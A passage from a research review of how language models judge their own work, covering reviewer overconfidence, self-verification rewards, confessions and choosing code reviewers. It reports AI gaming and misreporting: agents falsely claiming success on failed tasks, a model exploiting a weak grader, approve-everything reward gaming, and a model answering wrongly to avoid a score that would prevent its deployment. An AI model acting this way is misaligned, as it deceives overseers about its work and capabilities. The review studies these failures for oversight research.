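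One example can't establish that plausible patches reassure reviewers, and the averages support this only partly. If the effect were general, estimates should have risen after the work. GPT's rose by about 3 points, while Gemini's fell by 22 and Claude's by 3. Anchoring could still have raised the estimates for faulty patches relative to working ones, which would lower discrimination. The selection problem offers another explanation. The same model wrote and reviewed each patch, so the gap in knowledge that caused a mistake may also have kept the reviewer from noticing it. A direct test of anchoring would have the reviewer write down the task's risks before seeing the patch.

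### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

If reviewers accept a patch because it looks reasonable, telling them to look for faults might help. Kaddour and colleagues tested a prompt that said "Your job is to find problems" and asked for edge cases, failure modes and gaps before the estimate.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs worked well on a patch for OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The patch was meant to make a new book identifier available in search results, and it added the identifier to the list of fields that the software fetches. The ordinary reviewer found this consistent with how the code treated other identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further and found that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response. It gave the patch a 25% chance of success, and the patch failed.

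Because these agents fail most of their tasks, a prompt that lowered every estimate by the same amount would improve calibration, but it would not help anyone choose between two patches. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for working and faulty patches.

| Model | Mean estimate, ordinary review | Mean estimate, bug search | Fall for working patches | Fall for faulty patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
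|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 61% | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 62% | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 47% | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the fall was nearly uniform. The prompt made the model more pessimistic about everything, much as a verifier can flag more errors by lowering its threshold. The researchers could correct GPT's overconfidence with less computation by using Platt scaling, which fits a curve that adjusts stated probabilities to match known results. The curve keeps the estimates in the same order, so it doesn't change discrimination. It reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug search reduced it to 0.30. If the researchers fitted and tested the curve on the same 100 patches, 0.01 understates the error to expect on new tasks. Fitting the curve also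 requires tasks with known outcomes.

Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for faulty patches than for working ones, so the bug search may have helped these reviewers tell the two apart. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). The bug search cost more than twice as much per patch, $0.52 against $0.23.

Even with this prompt, every model remained overconfident by 20 to 40 points. The models were also not clearly better at telling successes from failures than when they made forecasts before starting work. Claude's discrimination score was 0.64 both times, while Gemini did slightly better with the bug search and GPT did worse.

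### Estimates for another model's patches

Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether self-preference could explain the overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini each reviewed its own patches and the other's.

| Reviewer | Author of the patch | Mean estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT | 74% | 0.55 |
| GPT | Gemini | 51% | 0.39 |
| Gemini | Gemini | 72% | 0.57 |
| Gemini | GPT | 91% | 0.55 |

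GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, by 19 points. GPT's preference may therefore not come from having written the patches. GPT had solved 35 of the 100 tasks and Gemini 22, so GPT's patches probably deserved somewhat higher estimates. The reviewers also overrated each other's patches, so self-preference cannot be the main cause of the overconfidence. Neither reviewer showed any sign of being better at telling good patches from bad in the other model's work than in its own, although 25 tasks are too few to detect anything but a large difference.

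Language models don't seem to favor their own ideas when they forecast results before the work is done, at least in machine-learning research. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), five models proposed ideas for experiments and predicted the results of their own and each other's. After adjusting for the quality of each idea and each model's general optimism, models were 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.08.

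### When the working agent makes the estimates

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had the agent doing the task estimate its own chance of success, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent for every estimate. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a different set of real software problems. Each agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every tool call, and gave a final estimate after submitting its solution. Barkan and colleagues told the agents in the prompt that the accuracy of these estimates mattered more than solving the task.

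The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the agents became familiar with a task. Discrimination was significantly better after submission than after the first step for four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. This study used five times as many tasks as the other, so the result is fairly good evidence that some models judge finished work better than they foresee failure. The other six models, including all the Claude models, did not improve significantly. Reasoning models did no better than the rest.

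The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their discrimination improved in the early steps because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail. Several models recovered some of the loss when asked to reflect on the submitted solution.

This rise contrasts with the collapse in Claude's confidence that Kaddour and colleagues observed when an outside agent read the record. An agent may judge its own progress more favourably than an observer running the same model does, which would fit self-attribution bias. But the two studies also used different Claude models, prompts and tasks, and the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are harder. Nobody seems to have tested the same model in both roles on the same runs.

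Barkan and colleagues also asked models to predict, before attempting each of 1,140 short Python problems, whether they would solve it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they would fail. The more capable Claude models made better forecasts, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning for this test, because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the problem before giving its forecast.

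The researchers then tested how models act on their forecasts. Each model received nine successive job offers, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a faulty one, and learned the result of every job it accepted. The jobs were chosen so that the model could do half of them. All the models made roughly rational choices given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high and stayed above 50% on average despite repeated failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious overall, like GPT when looking for bugs, but no better at recognising the jobs it would fail.

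Newer agents also claim success on tasks they have failed. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote code to control a robot and decided from camera images and sensor readings whether they had completed the task. In 75 attempts, OpenAI's Astra failed 20 times and falsely claimed success in three of those failures (15%). Anthropic's Opus did so in 34% of its failures with one set of tools and 27% with another. These agents could see the physical results of their actions, which should have made success easier to judge than it is from reading a patch without running it.

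### Whether a model can best predict its own success

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model can forecast its own success better than another model can, given its direct access to what it knows. They used two models of the same design that had learned from different texts, and trivia questions that only one of the two could answer. Model A's average P(IK), the probability it gave that it knew the answer, was 46% on the questions only it could answer and 41% on those only model B could. Model B's averages were 48% on the questions only it could answer and 41% on those only A could. The forecasts therefore reflected some knowledge specific to each model, but mostly how hard a question was for models in general.

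Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found a similar result in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the internal state of either that model or another as it read the question. Across all questions, the model's own state gave no general advantage. The models succeeded or failed together on about 75% to 80% of questions, so a prediction about one usually held for another. On the questions where they differed, a model's own state was about 5% better for factual questions and no better for maths. The advantage may have appeared only for factual questions because they depend on whether a particular model has the fact in memory.

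These studies used internal states or special training. When models are only asked whether they can answer a question, the advantage may disappear. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks before they attempted them. When one model answered yes and another no, they checked whether the one that answered yes did better. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), the average was 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for olympiad maths. Even this small effect disappeared when they compared only models of similar accuracy.

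On another maths benchmark, the effect remained only between reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning models had often solved the problem before saying whether they could, so they were judging finished work. Barkan and colleagues prevented this by switching reasoning off.

Moran and Whiting also compared how well a model's success was predicted by its confidence in itself and by the average yes-or-no answer of all the models. The average was the better predictor in six of seven cases. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.75 with the pooled answers and 0.62 with its own. Pooling cancels out individual errors, so the average could predict better even if each model had some private knowledge of its abilities. The comparison between pairs of models is stronger evidence that models have little such knowledge, although yes-or-no answers may hide small differences in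 confidence that percentages would show.

Other studies conflict on whether models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models received a record of their past behaviour and predicted what they would do next. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself. But in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), models generally estimated the distribution of their own outputs better than other models could.

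*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible explanation, from earlier research, of how a model could predict its own answers well without observing its own workings. A model predicts another model better the more similar the two are, and every model is most similar to itself. This kind of self-prediction would not help a model foresee failure, because it can be certain which answer it will give and wrongly certain that the answer is right.

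## Training a model to grade its own work

Coding agents stayed overconfident about their own patches even when a prompt told them to look for bugs. Developers can go beyond prompting and train a model to judge its own work by rewarding accurate verdicts. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model both to write mathematical proofs and to find errors in them.

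Most training in mathematics rewards a model when its final answer matches a known one. This doesn't suit proofs, which may have no final answer, and it can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. According to Shao and colleagues, models trained this way often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws.

### A verifier and a check on the verifier

The DeepSeek team collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or critical gap.

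The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults it finds, and gives a score on the same scale. If the experts' score is *s* and the verifier's is *s′*, its reward is

score reward = 1 − |*s′* − *s*|.

A verifier that gives 0.5 to a fatally flawed proof therefore earns 0.5, and one that gives it 1 earns nothing.

This reward has a loophole. If a proof fails in its last step, a verifier that scores it 0 because of an imaginary mistake in the second step still gets the full reward. The mathematicians therefore also rated the verifier's written analyses, and the team used these ratings to train a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. The team multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.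 The improvement may be overstated, because the ratings came from the same meta-verifier used to train the verifier.

### What the proof writer earns for admitting a flaw

At first, the proof writer's only reward was the score the verifier gave its proof. It could improve a proof when given outside feedback. But when asked to write and assess a proof in the same reply, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so the size of the gap is unknown.

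The writer and the verifier were judging the same proofs, so the gap can't be due to one of them facing harder errors. The writer probably didn't lack checking skill entirely, because the team built it from the verifier's weights in each round of training. Training to write proofs may have weakened that skill. The format may also have contributed, as it did when models rated patches in the study by Khullar and colleagues. The paper doesn't separate these explanations.

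The team then changed the reward. The writer now had to follow each proof with an analysis and a score in the verifier's format. Let *s* be the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* the writer's own score, and *m* the meta-verifier's rating of the writer's analysis. If the reply has the right format,

reward = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s′* − *s*|) × *m*.

Suppose a proof divides both sides of an equation by *x* − *y* without dealing with the case where *x* equals *y*. In this invented example, the verifier treats the omission as minor and gives the proof 0.5.

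| What the writer does | *s* | *s′* | *m* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the flaw, and the analysis gets no credit | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Denies the flaw, and the analysis gets full credit | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Admits the flaw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Repairs the flaw and gives the proof full marks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Admitting the flaw earns a higher reward than denying it, even if the meta-verifier wrongly accepts the denial. Admitting it doesn't lower the first term, which depends on the verifier's score and not on the writer's. Repairing the flaw earns the most. If the flaw had been fatal, denying it would have earned 0 and admitting it 0.24.

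The formula doesn't reward a well-calibrated degree of doubt. If a proof is either perfect or fatally flawed, and the analysis gets the same rating either way, the writer does best to give the proof full marks whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A writer that is 55% sure should therefore give the same score as one that is 99% sure.

### Results of repeated self-checking

Shao and colleagues tested whether the trained writer could use its own assessments. The writer produced a proof and an assessment of it, received both back, and revised the proof until it gave the proof full marks or had made eight attempts. The team ran this 32 times on each of the 31 problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as the team allowed more attempts. When the team used the writer's own scores to select the best of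 the 32 proofs for each problem, the selected proofs scored well above the average.

The team's final verifier scored each proof by analyzing it 32 times. Since the writer had trained on the verifier's verdicts, the two could share mistakes about what counts as a valid proof. The experiment also had no version in which the writer revised without assessing itself, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts. The selection result is stronger evidence of useful self-assessment, because scores unrelated to quality would not have picked out better proofs.

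In a larger search, the same model wrote 64 proofs of each problem, checked each proof 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the others, the writer typically identified the real faults in its proofs, the reverse of its earlier behaviour. However, the 64 checks were separate from the reply that contained the proof, so the competition scores are weak evidence of how well the model judges a proof in the same reply.

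Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, largely copied DeepSeek's reward when they trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra to write proofs, but they gave the proof a weight of 1 and the self-analysis a weight of 0, so self-assessment was not rewarded. Their system combined this model with two other versions of Nemotron and used separate calls for checking. It scored 30 out of 42 at IMO 2026, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Rewarding self-assessment is therefore not necessary for this level of performance if a system can run many separate checks. However, one of the other two versions had learned from examples that included self-evaluations, so the system still had some training in self-assessment.

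### Solving and checking in one model

Several projects from 2026 train a single model on both tasks with simpler rewards. In *FABSVer*, Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen2.5 models solve a maths problem and then label their answer correct or incorrect in the same reply. The reward is 1 for a right answer labelled correct, 0.5 for a right answer labelled incorrect, 0.25 for a wrong answer labelled incorrect, and 0 for a wrong answer labelled correct.

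This reward also favours admitting a known mistake, but it can favour labelling an answer correct even when the answer is probably wrong. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, labelling it correct earns *q* on average, and labelling it incorrect earns 0.5*q* + 0.25(1 − *q*). Labelling it correct earns more whenever *q* is above one third. A model that assigns its answer a 40% chance of being right therefore maximises its expected reward by calling it correct.

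Early in training, the models labelled almost all their answers correct. The share of accurate verdicts rose only because the models solved more problems, which Pan and colleagues call free-riding. The models began to identify their mistakes only when their progress on solving problems slowed. The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks. The results for models trained only to solve problems come from an earlier study.

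| Model and training | Right answers | Accurate verdicts | Accuracy of always saying "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, solving only | 24.0% | 26.8% | 76.0% |
| 1.5B, solving and checking | 26.6% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 3B, solving only | 32.5% | 35.8% | 67.5% |
| 3B, solving and checking | 33.9% | 77.0% | 66.1% |
| 7B, solving only | 41.7% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| 7B, solving and checking | 44.1% | 73.7% | 55.9% |

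The models trained only to solve problems graded their own answers accurately about as often as they answered correctly, which is what would happen if they approved nearly everything. Training on both solving and grading changed this without reducing their ability to solve problems.

The last column, which is not in the paper, shows that the improvement in checking is smaller than it looks. The smallest model got most problems wrong, so it could score 73% by rejecting every answer. A model that approved every answer on the easier benchmarks and rejected every answer on the harder ones would score 76%, 73% and 68% at the three sizes, only 4 to 6 points below the trained models. The training may have taught the models to recognise hard problems more than to find mistakes. Miss rates and false alarm rates would help settle this.

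Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained some Qwen2.5 models only to solve maths problems and others only to check their own solutions. The training for checking used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which removed the incentive to approve everything. Training to solve did not make the models correspondingly better at checking, but training to check made them about as good at solving as training to solve did. The largest model's average accuracy was 38.4% after training to check and 38.9% after training to solve. The model trained to check also used about a quarter as many tokens.

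The skill extended to another model's work. The next table shows how often the models correctly judged solutions by a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

For the 7B model, practice at solving problems helped almost as much as practice at checking solutions, so the two skills may become less separate as models grow. The gains on another model's solutions also suggest that the training improved checking in general. A general improvement is useful, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between how a model handles its own errors and how it handles errors in answers it is given.

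Chen, Wang and colleagues also planted mistakes in partly finished solutions and had the 7B models continue them, much as Tsui did. The model trained to check reached the right answer significantly more often than the other two. Training on verdicts can therefore help a model correct more planted errors, as fine-tuning on correction traces did for Llama.

All these methods depend on labels from outside the model, such as known answers or expert scores. If a model's own verdicts set its reward, it can get more reward by approving everything. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls this "always-yes collapse" and reports that such training can lower task performance unless something counteracts it. The paper traces the problem partly to shared biases, since the answers a model produces most easily may also be those it is most overconfident about.

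### Code, science and instructions

Some of the evidence from outside mathematics comes from programming. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write solutions and to compare pairs of them. Models often give high scores to plausible wrong solutions when they judge them one at a time, and Singh and colleagues found that they do better when they compare two. With several attempts per problem, the trained model gained 7% to 9% over both ordinary training and joint training that scores each solution separately. The accuracy of its first attempts also rose by up to 8.7% in one programming test. But a comparison only shows which solution looks better, and the model still picks one when every attempt is wrong. A system that must be able to reject answers therefore needs a separate check of whether each one is correct.

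*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tested self-checking in maths, programming, science and instruction following. As models learned to solve more problems, they also became better at judging whether their final results were right, which seems to conflict with Chen, Wang and colleagues' findings. However, their step-by-step checking could get worse. Better problem-solving alone could explain part of the improvement in judging final results, because a model that approves its answers by default judges them correctly more often as it solves more problems. Checking each step worked better than judging the result in maths and programming but much worse in instruction following, so a method that works in maths may fail elsewhere even if the training succeeds. A model trained to use tools over many turns was much better at step-by-step checking than models trained on other single domains, perhaps because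 it had to keep evaluating what each tool returned.

### Confessions

Many tasks have no known answer or expert score, and a model can also fail by ignoring an instruction or cheating. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes its answer as usual and then, prompted by a system message, writes a separate report called a *confession*. The report lists the instructions that applied, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model rewards the report only for honesty. This reward never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it gained by cheating.

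In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts are wrong. In its confession, the model then reports that it did not follow the instruction.

In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model failed and did not confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of its failures that it did not confess depends on how often it failed. That share would be about 9% if it failed in half of the cases and 22% if it failed in a fifth. According to OpenAI, when the model did not confess a failure, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise that it had made a mistake.

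OpenAI's researchers expected honesty to be easier than deception. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, give the example of a programming task on which an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and cheating has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a false denial may also have a 50% chance of fooling the grader, but an admission that shows exactly how the model cheated will almost certainly convince it. This is supported by an experiment with the word-count task, in which the grader was a weaker model that counted badly. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, but its confessions, trained with the same grader, became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly 100% of the failures.

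The argument applies less well to honest mistakes. A model that has cheated can present evidence of it, but one that has overlooked a bug will sincerely report that the code works. A grader can refute this report only by finding the bug, and because it has no correct answers to check against, it may reward the false report. Frequent admissions of missed word counts are therefore poor evidence that confessions would reveal subtle errors in a proof or a program.

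Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved well, its reports were mostly accurate even without the training. When it had misbehaved, the untrained model often said it was unsure, and the trained model was much more likely to report that it had broken an instruction. On one test, the reports seemed to get worse. The model had been told that a high score would prevent its deployment, and it admitted giving wrong answers without saying it had done so to avoid a high score.

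The model confesses in the same conversation as it answers, which may expose the confession to self-attribution bias. Barak and colleagues think this could also help, because the model can still draw on the internal states it had while answering. They had not yet tested whether confessions are more accurate for a model's own answers than for another model's.

Other research suggests that training a model to admit mistakes can also lead it to admit misconduct. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an earlier method that trained models to admit factual errors on simple questions. The models also admitted hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

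### Missing knowledge

Rewarding a model for accurate self-assessment helps most when the model has signs of an error but ignores them. The reward can't by itself give the model the fact or the mathematics it would need to find a mistake. If a proof relies on a false lemma that both the writer and the verifier accept, the writer gets the full reward for declaring the proof correct.

Automatic labels can strengthen such an error. As DeepSeek's proofs improved, the team stopped asking experts to score them. Instead, the verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. A proof with no confirmed faults entered the training data with a score of 1. A flaw that the verifier consistently missed would therefore teach it to accept similar flaws. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks, so this may have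 been rare.

Repeated checking, too, helps only if the verifier has the knowledge to detect the flaw. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which also trains a verifier with a meta-verifier's ratings, requires a proof to pass eight checks, and the Nemotron system required 16. If a verifier notices a flaw half the time and the checks are independent, the flaw has a 0.4% chance of passing all eight. Extra checks also add false alarms, as separate questions about each step did in the test by Tyen and colleagues.

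At IMO 2026, the Nemotron system's verifiers and a separate jury of models both estimated its total at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the graders gave the proofs one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a shared blind spot, consistent with the correlated errors found in other groups of models. The blind spot was small, since the models had given the two proofs only about four of 14 possible points.

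The choice of training examples matters too. Chen, Wang and colleagues discarded every problem on which all of a model's sampled answers were wrong, because they offered little training signal. This also removed many of the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues found hardest to detect, so the models had less practice at recognising them.

Outside labels can still teach a model where its knowledge is unreliable. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger model. The correct decision depended on how the model had done in five earlier attempts at the question. They scored the decisions by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises a model that always makes the same choice. Reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen3-4B from 0.51 to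 0.80 in maths and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science, and the skill transferred to subjects and datasets not used in training. The model lost no problem-solving ability, whereas fine-tuning it to output only the correct decision left it with 13% of its original performance in maths.

The trained model could make a good decision without knowing the right answer or finding an error. In maths, its decisions were about as good as those of a method that generates five full answers and checks whether they agree, which scored 0.78. The model used about 151 tokens per question to decide.

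## Choosing who reviews a model's work

Most people who use a language model cannot retrain it, but they can choose who reviews its work and what the reviewer sees. The reviewer is often another model, because people cannot read everything that models write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's automatic reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), paid contractors took about 50 minutes to review each short piece of code. At that pace, reviewing 100,000 changes would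 take more than 10,000 people a full working day.

The simplest reviewer is the same model in the same conversation, but self-attribution bias can make it lenient. In a fresh session, the model no longer sees the conversation but still has the same gaps in knowledge. A different model has partly different gaps, but it may be a weaker reviewer. Developers can also train a model specifically to find faults, though it may share gaps with the model it reviews if both come from the same base model.

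### Same conversation or fresh session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared the first two choices. Song Tae-Eun (not the Song of *Mind the Gap*) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 artefacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. One error made a Korean business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days. Another, in a script about MCP, a protocol for connecting models to tools, named OpenAI instead of Anthropic as the protocol's creator.

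Claude reviewed each artefact under four conditions, with three runs per condition. In the first, it reviewed the artefact once in the conversation that had produced it, and in the second, it did so twice. In the third, it reviewed the artefact in a fresh session with no other context. The fourth also used a fresh session but included the original request.

Song scored the reviews by *F1*, which combines two shares. *Precision* is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and *recall* is the share of planted errors that the review finds:

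F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If a reviewer reports four problems in an artefact and two of them match planted errors, its precision is 50%. With five planted errors in total, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 44%. The table averages these scores over the individual reviews.

| Claude's review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artefact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
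| Same conversation, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session scored higher than a single review in the same conversation, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.26), and the single review found slightly more of the planted errors. The fresh session did significantly better than the repeated review (p = 0.004). Much of that lead comes from the first run, where the fresh session scored 37.2% and the repeated review 18.7%, while in the third run their scores were level.

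The prompt's wording may also have lowered the repeated review's score. It asked Claude to check everything again, "focusing especially on parts you did not point out before". If the score counts only the second list of problems, a model that followed this instruction would lose credit for errors it had already reported.

The data have other weaknesses. A Claude session copied the reviews into result files without keeping the original output. For the third run of the single same-conversation review, 92% of the findings appear word for word in the script that wrote those files, so Song could not confirm that they came from a review and excluded the run. Including it would make the fresh session's lead over a single review statistically significant (p = 0.043). Many of the fresh-session reviews were in English, but the scoring program compared their wording with Korean descriptions of the errors,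 so it may have scored them too low.

These results are compatible with the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues found, which depends on the work being in the model's own turn. Song's prompt for the same-conversation review pastes the artefact into the user's message, so Claude may have read the planted errors as outside text in every condition. The experiment mainly tests whether the earlier conversation interferes with a review, and it gives little sign of interference in a single review.

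### Errors that two reviewers both miss

A second reviewer is only useful for errors that the first one missed. Suppose that two reviewers each miss half of the errors. If their misses are independent, the second catches half of what the first missed, and a quarter of the errors escape both. If the reviewers have similar gaps in knowledge and the second misses 80% of what the first missed, 40% escape:

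share that escapes = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did).

If two reviewers each miss 50 of 100 errors, and their misses are independent, the second should catch about 25 errors that the first missed. If they tend to miss the same errors, the second might catch only 10. Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal the difference, because each misses 50 errors in both cases.

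A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better second choice. If it missed 60% of all errors, but independently of the first reviewer, both reviewers would miss only 30% of them.

### Adding a reviewer from another company

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, used the same artefacts and Claude reviews and added 540 reviews by three models from other companies. Song excluded 14 of these because the calls failed. The next table covers reviewers that saw only the artefact, in a fresh session.

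| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

No other model's score differed significantly from Claude's. Reviewers with higher recall always had lower precision, so they may differ partly in how readily they report a problem.

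Song then counted the planted errors that at least one of two reviews had found, using the first run for the mixed pair.

| Two reviews | Errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 | 42.7% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 twice, on 29 artefacts | 76 of 145 | 52.4% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the same 29 | 82 of 145 | 56.6% |

One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found significantly more errors than two Claude reviews (p = 0.006). But a single GPT-5.4 review also found more errors than a single Claude review, so replacing one Claude review with it could help even if both models tended to miss the same errors. The mixed pair also found more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, but that lead of about 4 points was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from using a different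 model and how much from using a better one.

The models missed many of the same errors. Claude's first review missed 94 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 missed 65 of those 94, or 69%, although it missed only 57% of all the errors. If their misses had been independent, about 54 errors would have escaped both, rather than 65. The models need not share a flaw for this to happen, since some errors may be hard for any reviewer. A second Claude review missed 86 of the 94, but it was also weaker overall, finding at most 37 errors. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude's first review and GPT-5.4 raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

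A different model also makes its own mistakes. Song classified 9.4% of the other models' unmatched findings as bias from their training, most often because the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. This classification relied on keywords, and nobody checked it by hand. Based on its average precision and recall, GPT-5.4 also reported roughly five unmatched findings per artefact, compared with about three for Claude. The mixed pair would therefore have given a person more false alarms to read, although some unmatched findings may be real defects that nobody planted.

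The best reviewer may depend on the type of work. On code, Claude in a fresh session had an F1 of 40.7%, while GPT-5.4 had 29.8% with only the artefact and 37.2% with the request as well. On tutorials, Claude had 24.5%, while GPT-5.4 had 40.7% with only the artefact and 42.1% with the request. All six conditions with other models scored higher there than all four with Claude. Song suggests using the same model for code and another model for documents, but each figure comes from only ten artefacts, and Song did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

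Neither of Song's papers has been through peer review, and the automatic scoring is unverified. A finding that points to the right line can get credit even if it describes the wrong problem. GPT-5.4 also ran in a tool that can read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentions the answer files, but it could still have read them.

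It matters more for choosing a reviewer that the errors were planted rather than Claude's own. Planted errors avoid the selection problem, so this experiment could understate what another model adds. Song's one check on natural errors doesn't support that, however. It used existing results from ReaLMistake, a benchmark of mistakes in answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Pairing a model's review of its own answers with a review by Claude 3 Opus caught 0.5 points more of the wrong answers than two reviews by the model itself, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. Compared with two self-reviews, the mixed pair raised more false alarms where it caught more errors and fewer where it caught fewer, which suggests that Claude mostly changed the threshold for flagging an answer. All these models are much older than those in the main experiment.

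### A reviewer trained to find bugs

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to criticise code written by ChatGPT (McAleese et al.). Both models started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint, so they differed in their later training rather than in their basic knowledge.

To train CriticGPT, OpenAI had contractors add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings. By a rough extrapolation, a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much initial training to match CriticGPT's success on inserted bugs.

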